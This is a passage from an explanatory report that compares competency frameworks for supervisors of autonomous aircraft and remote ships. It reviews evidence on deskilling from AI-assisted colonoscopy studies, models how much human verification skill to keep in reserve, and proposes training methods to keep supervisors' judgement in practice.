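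The code's full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires, and should have extra training in remote operation. This extra training covers the systems of the ship and the control centre, the particular ship an operator will work with, and emergencies. Operators should demonstrate what they have learned, but the code doesn't specify how. The FAA's Part 108 proposal, by contrast, leaves most training to the company.

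Under the code, operators should also have enough time to build awareness of a ship before they take over a watch. The landing supervisor at Grand Forks did not have that time. Watch duties should also keep operators attentive. That is a good aim, but the code gives no method for preventing the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described.

National authorities may count remote work as sea service when operators renew their certificates. This is practical, since an operator on shore can't easily keep going to sea. But operators could then go for years without using the skills they learned aboard ship. Renewal based on remote work would show that they had kept working, but not that they still had those skills.

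### ICAO's list for remote pilots

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, approved new training procedures for remote pilot licences in August 2018. They became applicable in November 2022, according to ICAO's *Approval of Amendment 6 to the PANS TRG RPV Licensing* (2018). The framework in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Training* (2020) has nine competencies:

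- situational awareness
- application of procedures
- communication
- flight path management through automation
- leadership, teamwork and self-management
- problem solving and decision making
- workload management
- coordination and handover
- management of abnormal situations

COPAC's *Pilot Competencies* (2026), from a Spanish professional body for pilots, gives airline pilots two competencies for managing the flight path, one through automation and one by hand. The remote pilot's list has only the one for automation. One of its behaviours still involves some hand flying: controlling the aircraft when the automation has degraded, using only the relationship between its attitude, speed and thrust. ICAO added "if applicable" to this behaviour, and it wouldn't apply to an aircraft without manual controls. The 2020 framework therefore doesn't require manual flight-path control from a supervisor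 who has no manual controls.

ICAO's framework covers judgement better than the ship lists do. It expects remote pilots to follow standard procedures unless departing from them would be safer, consider their options, and create solutions where no procedure exists. It also expects them to keep track of time and energy, and to act when necessary to protect the people below. The supervisors in the Global Hawk and Watchkeeper accidents needed several of these abilities. Few would dispute that the framework describes good behaviour, but it doesn't help an assessor decide whether a particular departure from procedure was wise.

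The framework covers systems knowledge less well. It requires a remote pilot to monitor the automation and its changes of mode, but no competency deals specifically with how the automation works. *Remote Pilot Competence*, a list from the UK Civil Aviation Authority with much of the same wording, adds a competency on applying knowledge, which includes the limits of the aircraft's systems and how they interact. An assessor could use it to test for the kind of knowledge gap that led to the Grand Forks crash.

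ICAO leaves the training organisation to design the assessment and set the standard that candidates must reach. The national licensing authority must then approve both. A school can therefore adapt the test to its own aircraft, but two schools could set quite different standards for the same competency.

### NASA's training for supervisors

NASA's Langley Research Center turned general descriptions like these into exercises. It needed people who could take full responsibility for drones flying out of sight, without a safety pilot in the field. In *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues describe how five qualified ground station operators trained for this role by completing three four-hour simulator sessions and then flying a real eight-rotor drone from a remote operations centre.

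The trainees had to deal with nine abnormal situations in the simulator. Three of them are particularly relevant to a supervisor without manual controls.

In the first, the drone loses its satellite positioning and begins a slow automatic descent, and the wind may carry it towards the edge of its permitted area. The trainee has to find its true position from other sources, then decide whether to let the descent continue or cut the motors. This is a good test of flight termination because the right choice depends on where the drone is drifting and how fast.

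In another exercise, the drone automatically starts to avoid an approaching aircraft, and the trainee has to decide whether its manoeuvre is enough. In a variant, the drone is near its boundary, so avoiding the aircraft conflicts with staying inside. Leaving the automation alone can be the correct decision here, and the UK criteria don't test that decision separately.

In the hardest exercise, the trainee loses both links to the drone, and another aircraft approaches as the drone returns automatically. The trainee can't send commands, so they have to follow the drone on a separate traffic display and tell the rest of the crew where it is and what it is doing. An exam based on choosing the right button would not test this skill.

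All five trainees qualified, and none had to repeat a scenario more than once. Instructors judged their decisions, confidence, communication and use of procedures. Revesz and colleagues acknowledged that these judgements were subjective and recommended developing objective measures. They also suggested studies with a control group, which theirs lacked, to test whether the training worked.

The instructors' observations cast doubt on confidence as a criterion. Some overconfident trainees, often those who had flown most recently and frequently, rushed and skipped steps. When instructors had trainees explain each step and the reason for it, these trainees often understood some systems superficially or incorrectly. A supervisor who acts without hesitation may not have noticed the difficulty. Asking for reasons seems a much better test, and a training provider could easily add it to any of the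 other lists.

### What the lists cover

The table compares the five main lists. For ships, airspace awareness means knowing about the traffic, hazards and weather around the vessel.

| List | Systems knowledge | Airspace awareness | Contingency decision-making | Judgement | How it is tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK tables | Detailed: automation, network, failures, software | Detailed, including the limits of cameras and sensors | Mainly recognising a problem and following procedures | Limited, mostly about doubtful information | One or more of training, simulator, practical work and examination |
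| Jung and colleagues | Detailed, with levels | Detailed, including work with few sensors | Taking over by alarm level; responding to malfunctions | Some, in assessing risks | No method or criterion in the tables |
| IMO | General training on ship and control centre | Time to build awareness before a watch | Emergency training and drills | No separate requirement | Demonstration and evaluation, with no set method |
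| ICAO | Limited, mainly modes and the state of the aircraft | Detailed, including what may happen next | Detailed, including problems with no procedure | Most explicit: options, risks and departures from procedure | Training organisation designs it; authority approves it |
| Revesz and colleagues | Contingency settings and emergency landing software | Detailed, using several traffic displays | Nine abnormal situations | Tested through choices such as whether to terminate | Instructor's opinion of simulator and live flights |

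Every list includes, in some form, understanding or monitoring the automation, knowing where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, preparing for contingencies, responding to failures and to a poor or lost link, and communicating clearly. Regulators and researchers in two industries chose these items for different vehicles, which is a reasonable argument for including them in a supervisor's training. This agreement doesn't prove that they are the right items, because the groups shared many assumptions. The ship lists build on existing standards for seafarers, and ICAO's framework resembles the one for airline pilots.

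The lists agree much less about judgement. Where it appears at all, it is usually a general description or an instructor's opinion.

### Taking out manual control

Removing manual control from the UK tables would delete the six entries on steering and propulsion and the one on manual override, leaving 91 of the 98. The ICAO framework would lose even less, and NASA would drop a live exercise in which trainees control the drone manually from the workstation.

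However, some of the remaining entries would mean something different for a supervisor. An operator who takes the helm can bypass the automation that has gone wrong, but a supervisor's command usually goes through the automation, so the faulty part may have to carry it out. At Docklands, for example, the drones couldn't maintain the hold they had accepted. A supervisor's duty to intervene therefore means choosing a command that doesn't rely on whatever has failed, and giving it while the aircraft can still carry it out. The closest entries in the lists cover how a degraded system affects the vehicle's other functions. A list for supervisors should also cover what each command depends on.

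The division of roles would also change. Jung and colleagues proposed that a navigator who is monitoring could pass a difficult ship to a senior colleague who is better at steering it. A senior aircraft supervisor would have the same commands as a junior one. Handing over an aircraft would help only if the senior supervisor had better judgement, more time or more authority, so an employer would have to select and train senior staff for those things.

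Testing would also become harder. An examiner can measure how far a ship strays from its course or how hard it touches the quay, but can't measure a well-timed decision to wait in the same way. The outcome isn't a reliable test either, because an aircraft may land safely after a poor decision. This may be partly why the lists rely so heavily on whether someone followed the procedure.

Under the IMO code's rule on manual control, the means of overriding a ship's navigation system should be simple, work immediately, and be independent of the system it controls. Designers of autonomous aircraft could adapt this rule by providing an independent route for a few commands, such as landing or flight termination, even when the aircraft has no manual controls. The supervisor could then still send those commands when the main automation is at fault.

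### Limits of the comparison

A ship can usually stop if something goes wrong. It may then drift into danger, but its operator often has time to call an engineer or send a tug. Most aircraft can't stop, because fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving and hovering uses energy quickly. NASA therefore required its drone to be able to land within two minutes at all times, which kept it within about 2,200 feet of a landing site. A supervisor whose aircraft is farther from a site has to make some decisions much earlier than a ship operator would, so criteria such as "promptly" are too vague for aircraft unless they include a time limit.

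The lists also have different purposes. IMO wrote a code for many countries, ICAO wrote a framework for schools to adapt, and NASA wrote a course for a few people with one type of drone. A gap in the IMO code may just mean that IMO expected national authorities to fill it.

None of the lists is evidence that people keep the competencies they describe. Jung and colleagues used task analyses and expert opinion to work out what operators should be able to do, but did not test whether trained operators could still do it a year later. NASA's course provides a little evidence on forgetting. Trainees who went two or three weeks between sessions often forgot some of what they had learned and needed to go over it again. NASA set a 90-day currency requirement for qualified supervisors, which normally means they must have operated within the previous 90 days. People who have finished training probably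 forget more slowly than people halfway through it, but NASA did not report testing anyone after a 90-day gap.

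## How judgement can be kept in use without flying

The competency lists describe what supervisors should be able to do, but not how they can keep those abilities. Research on pilots only partly answers this, because pilots use judgement while also handling an aircraft. Doctors who use AI to help them notice things are in a more similar position, and researchers have measured how well they do when it is switched off.

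### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor steers the camera by hand with or without the software, so if working with it weakens the doctor's skills, the most likely to suffer are recognising a growth and judging where to look.

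Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

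Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Other changes during the study are the strongest reason to doubt that this was skill loss. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raised this problem and added that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.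 The reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the patients.

A change in patients or workload could also explain the results with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using the software, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Skill loss could explain this drop only if it outweighed the software's help. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could be partly chance, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

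Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it. The study doesn't show whether the doctors had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like and need practice, or had stopped looking hard and need a different way of working.

Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years with the software in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Detection without AI did not fall, and the doctors who were better at the start seemed to improve. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) disputed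 this reassuring reading because doctors found more invasive cancers without the software than with it, and suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the patients probably differed.

The Norwegian study is the more direct test because it removed the AI software altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after, but after adjustment their final rate was no better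 than their initial one. The study didn't count smaller polyps, which a less attentive doctor might miss first, and its margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

Together, these studies suggest that a rapid, general loss of recognition skill is unlikely, though a smaller loss is possible. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also treats the Polish result as an early signal. All these doctors still examined every patient themselves and kept finding growths. A supervisor whose aircraft rarely needs help gets much less practice, so the Norwegian and Japanese results are only modestly reassuring.

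### How much skill to hold in reserve

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, September 2026) sets out a way to calculate how much skill an organisation needs for its people to check work when their usual software checker fails. The paper is economic theory, and its example numbers are illustrative.

The model measures how well somebody can tell faulty work from sound work, using a standard score called d′ ("d-prime"):

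d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly rejected).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. Somebody who guesses, or who rejects everything, scores zero.

The model then squares this score and divides it into three parts:

d′² = B + K + G.

B is what people can tell without special training, K is what their trained skill adds, and G is what the software adds. If the software fails completely, G drops to zero. A fixed share of K, called q, remains after each period, and practice or training adds to K after a delay.

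The model assumes that people and software contribute independent evidence, which would be false if both relied on the same bad wind forecast. It also assumes that everyone knows the software has failed. It leaves out response time and whether people have been following the situation. It therefore covers whether a supervisor can recognise a bad plan, but not whether they can do so soon enough.

Its main result is that better software can leave people less prepared. When the software works well, extra human skill prevents few errors, so an organisation trying to keep its total costs down pays for less practice. The table shows the paper's example.

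| Software checker | Routine work kept for practice | Faults caught with software working | Faults caught when it first fails | Faults caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this example bears the full cost of every missed fault, yet it still saves money on average by accepting poor performance at the start of each failure and retraining quickly. That may be reasonable for an office that can delay its work, but a supervisor with a minute and a half to choose a landing site has to rely on the skill they already have.

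Gan and Gan don't recommend one share of work to reserve for people. They start from the share of faults that people must catch without the software, and work out the skill this requires, K*. If new training takes L periods to start helping, and no other training is already under way, the organisation must hold at least

K = K* ÷ q^(L − 1)

when the software fails. The division allows for the skill that people will lose while they wait.

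In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people who did 20% of tasks without AI kept 92% more capability than in the baseline. But this figure depends on rates of skill loss fitted to single results, including the Polish one, so 20% is a poor basis for a rule.

### A worked example for a supervisor

Suppose software proposes diversions and a second program checks each one against the wind and the remaining energy. The employer wants supervisors to catch 80% of unsafe proposals when the second program is down, while rejecting no more than 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that untrained people would score 0.25 on the squared scale, that supervisors lose 10% of their trained skill each month without practice, and that new training takes three months to help.

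| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed without the program | 1.28 + 0.84 | 2.12 |
| The same, squared | 2.12² | about 4.51 |
| Part that must come from trained skill | 4.51 − 0.25 | 4.26 |
| Trained skill needed when the program fails | 4.26 ÷ 0.9² | 5.26 |

A supervisor with this much skill would catch about 86% of unsafe proposals on the day the program failed, and still 80% two months later. If the employer made no allowance for forgetting, it would meet its target only on the first day.

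Keeping trained skill at 5.26 means replacing a tenth of it, about 0.53, every month. If tests showed that one practice session adds 0.15, each supervisor would need four sessions a month. Supervisors would need less practice if the employer tolerated more false alarms. Allowing them to reject 20% of safe proposals would lower the skill needed from 5.26 to about 3.19. That is reasonable when the aircraft has an hour of energy left, but not when rejecting a safe site leaves no other within reach.

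Measuring all this would be difficult. With 100 unsafe and 100 safe proposals in a test, the standard error of the score would be about 0.22, as large as the gap between the scores of a supervisor who catches 80% and one who catches 86%. An employer would have to combine results from several supervisors or repeat the test with new cases. But even a rough measure of whether supervisors can spot a bad plan would be more useful than a record of their hours at the workstation.

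### How fast thinking skills fade

The 10% monthly loss in this example is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (July 2026) estimates half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. If the supervisor's trained skill halved every 48 days, they would have to start by catching 97% of unsafe proposals to be sure of still catching 80% two months later. With a half-life of 106 days, starting at 90% would be enough.

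These half-lives are less precise than they look. Krakauer collected no new data, but fitted a curve to the overall trend in a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which had pooled 189 results from 53 studies. The curve is

loss = A × (1 − e^(−mt)),

where t is the number of days without practice, A is the loss at which the curve levels off, and m sets how fast it gets there. The half-life is the time taken to reach half of A, which isn't the same as losing half the skill. Somebody who starts at 90% correct and would eventually fall to 60% would be at 75% after one half-life.

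The estimate is given without a margin of error, and the pooled studies covered many kinds of task, learned to different standards. Those standards matter because how well people perform at the end of training is the main predictor of how much they retain, according to a review cited in *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019). The half-lives also describe people who had stopped practising altogether, whereas a working supervisor goes without practice only in the rarer decisions.

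Results vary widely between studies. Gawron describes a 1978 study in which people learned an industrial painting process with 83 steps and showed no significant loss after 70 days. With a 48-day half-life, almost two-thirds of the eventual loss should have appeared by then. Park and colleagues fitted rates of loss to four different skills and reported a 25-fold range, but they compared rates per session, per week and per month as if they were in the same units. Per month, their rate for colonoscopy is more than 40 times their rate for pilots.

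The claim that thinking skills fade faster than physical ones has better support than the numbers, so it would be a mistake to write 48 days into a rule. In a 1972 study of simulated spaceflight that Gawron also covers, people's grasp of procedures had deteriorated badly after one month without practice, while their continuous control declined only moderately until about three months. An employer could reasonably start with monthly practice of rare decisions and adjust the interval after testing its own supervisors.

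### Choosing before seeing the software's choice

Supervisors can practise judgement in several ways without flight controls, although nobody appears to have tested these methods on supervisors of autonomous aircraft. The simplest is to briefly hide the software's proposal until the supervisor has looked at the weather, energy and available sites, committed to a diversion and noted the main reason for it.

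This mainly exercises judgement, because the supervisor has to rank the sites instead of deciding whether the software's ranking looks acceptable. The best evidence comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Gan and Gan cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI. A warning is probably not enough, since Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors who had been trained to use AI.

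That evidence concerns decisions made on the spot and doesn't show that the habit preserves judgement over months. The closest evidence for that comes from Volz's students, who lost half as much skill if they kept working out the answers themselves. Sánchez also recommends forming a view before consulting the software, but calls the benefit a hypothesis.

Before departure, the supervisor could choose alternative landing sites before seeing those in the plan. This would take a minute or two and could happen on several flights a day, whereas hiding the software's proposal in a real emergency would waste time the aircraft may not have. Someone also has to review the cases where the supervisor and the software disagree. If the software's answer always counts as correct, supervisors will learn to predict the software, including its mistakes.

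### Simulated failures with unfamiliar causes

A simulator can present a familiar symptom with a cause the supervisor hasn't seen before. For example, an aircraft might report low energy because of a faulty sensor, a stronger headwind than forecast or a failing battery. The supervisor has to identify the cause before choosing a command, so the exercise uses systems knowledge and contingency decision-making together.

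The argument for practising failures with unfamiliar causes rests partly on the 747 pilots, who got no measurable benefit from their airlines' training on puzzling readings. A 1972 review summarised by Gawron supports it more directly. The review concluded that specific training is best for a single specific task, but general training is better when people train for longer and the task involves uncertainty. Evidence for simulation in general includes a 2011 analysis of medical education, cited by Gan and Gan, in which simulator training with deliberate practice was better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. None of this research tested whether practising varied failures prepares people for one that nobody thought to include.

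Some exercises should have no fault, or a fault that the aircraft is already handling correctly, as in Watchkeeper WK050's go-around. Scoring should count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones.

Trainers will run out of surprises because supervisors tell one another what was in last month's session. Companies could share cases and build new ones from their own incident reports. They would also need to make the sessions compulsory. US nuclear plants are a useful model. Gan and Gan describe rules that require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and, every year, to pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events. Of these three requirements, the FAA's proposal for flight coordinators includes only the minimum working time, set at five hours a year.

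### Explaining what the aircraft will do next

Supervisors can regularly practise predicting what the aircraft will do if nobody sends a command, both on live flights and in a simulator. The same question would have exposed the gap at Grand Forks. The supervisor gives an answer and the reason for it, then watches to see whether the answer was right. This uses systems knowledge, and also airspace awareness if the answer has to include where the aircraft will be and what else will be there. Unlike most of a supervisor's work, it provides feedback within minutes.

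The best evidence that it can find gaps comes from NASA's course, where asking trainees for their reasons revealed that some confident ones understood the systems poorly. Whether it prevents forgetting is less certain, but older studies suggest that practice doesn't need live controls. Gawron describes Army trainees who learned to operate a missile launch station using a working station, the same station without power, or a reproduction. All three groups retained the skill equally well. In another study, people who rehearsed a spacecraft landing with a static display showed no significant loss after four months. But these people were rehearsing known procedures, which is easier than predicting what an automated system will do.

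The exercise works only if supervisors can find out how the aircraft decides. Krakauer argues that people keep their competence with a tool if they can reconstruct how it works, as with a map, and tend to lose it if they can't, as with satellite navigation. This is a theory, and where it places particular tools is an estimate, but it fits the problem well. A supervisor can learn to predict contingency logic that is a list of rules. If a manufacturer keeps the logic secret, or it is too complicated to explain, the supervisor can only memorise examples.

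### Reviewing real interventions

Supervisors can also learn by reviewing decisions that they or their colleagues made on real flights. In a useful review, the group would see only what the supervisor could see at the time and stop just before the decision. Each person would write down what they would do, then find out what happened. This exercises judgement most directly, because real cases include the awkward clients, tired colleagues and incomplete information that simulators tend to leave out.

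This method also has the weakest evidence of the four. Bainbridge's argument for feedback supports it only indirectly, as does the fact that Volz's students, who got no feedback, did not improve. Stanford, where Zhou works, has a comparable system in medicine. The hospital reports each doctor's detection rate and inspection time, and helps those with low rates. But a detection rate summarises hundreds of similar examinations, whereas a supervisor may make only a few real diversions a year.

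The outcome should stay hidden until everyone has answered, because people judge a decision more kindly if they know the aircraft landed safely. A simulator can replay the flight with a different command, or with none. The reviews should also include some flights on which the supervisor considered intervening but didn't. If they cover only interventions, supervisors will get very little practice in judging when to leave the aircraft alone. Supervisors will stop volunteering doubtful decisions if managers use the reviews to assign blame.

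### Whether anyone can keep watching

All four methods prepare a supervisor to make a decision, but a person or a system must first notice that one is needed. Casner doubted that people can keep monitoring a system that seldom fails, and the 747 pilots' minds did wander, which is consistent with that doubt. The fall in the Polish clinics may be another example if it was caused by a lapse of attention, although those doctors had far more to look at than a supervisor on a quiet flight.

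A supervisor can decide very well in a monthly simulator session and still miss a slow change on an ordinary afternoon, so more simulator practice won't solve this. One partial remedy is for supervisors to see faults more often. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in work to measure how many of them people catch. An employer could plant flawed plans among those awaiting approval, provided the software withdraws any approved ones before the aircraft leaves. This would give supervisors a reason to read each plan properly, and would also produce test results.

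Planting fake faults during a flight would be much riskier, since a supervisor dealing with one might miss a real problem. Having supervisors make brief predictions at each waypoint would be safer and would keep their understanding of the flight up to date, but no study shows that they would keep making them carefully through months of uneventful flights. Until one does, Casner's doubt is a good reason to rely mainly on alerts for monitoring. An employer shouldn't count on a supervisor to notice a rare fault that no alert covers, however well that supervisor does in the simulator.
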